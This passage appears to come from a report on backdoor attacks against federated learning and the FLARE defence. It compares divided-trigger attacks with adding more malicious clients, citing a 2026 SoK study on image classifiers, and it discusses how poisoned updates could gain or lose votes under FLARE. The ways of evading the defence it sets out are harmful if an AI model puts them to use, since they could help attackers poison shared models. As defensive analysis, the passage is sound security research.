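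FLARE's honest-majority requirement therefore matters most when the attackers' models are alike, which can happen even if the attackers never communicate. Honest clients train separately, and their models are similar because they run the same program on similar data. Copies of the same malware on similar devices could produce similar poisoned models for the same reason.

### More attackers or a divided trigger

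Some backdoor attacks divide the trigger among several malicious clients, each of which trains on one piece. Earlier studies reported that this makes a backdoor stronger and harder to detect. According to *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), those studies compared several attackers using a divided trigger with a single attacker using the whole one, so they could not separate the effect of dividing the trigger from that of adding attackers.

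In 875 training runs on image classifiers, Lian and colleagues found that the number of malicious clients affected the attack success rate more than whether those clients divided the trigger among themselves. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Dividing the trigger among the same number of attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned.

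These findings don't show how well FLARE handles a divided trigger. Lian and colleagues list the defences used in 19 earlier attack studies. They don't name FLARE, but for one study they give only the number of defences, 15. Dividing the trigger could make the attack easier or harder for FLARE to detect. Attackers who train on different pieces may produce less similar models and so give one another fewer votes. But a smaller piece may disturb the model's outputs on clean probes less.

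In one of Lian and colleagues' settings, a single attacker that sent poisoned updates four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. Under FLARE's voting, four attackers in the same round could each get three votes from the others, but a single attacker in four separate rounds would have to rely on votes from honest clients every time.
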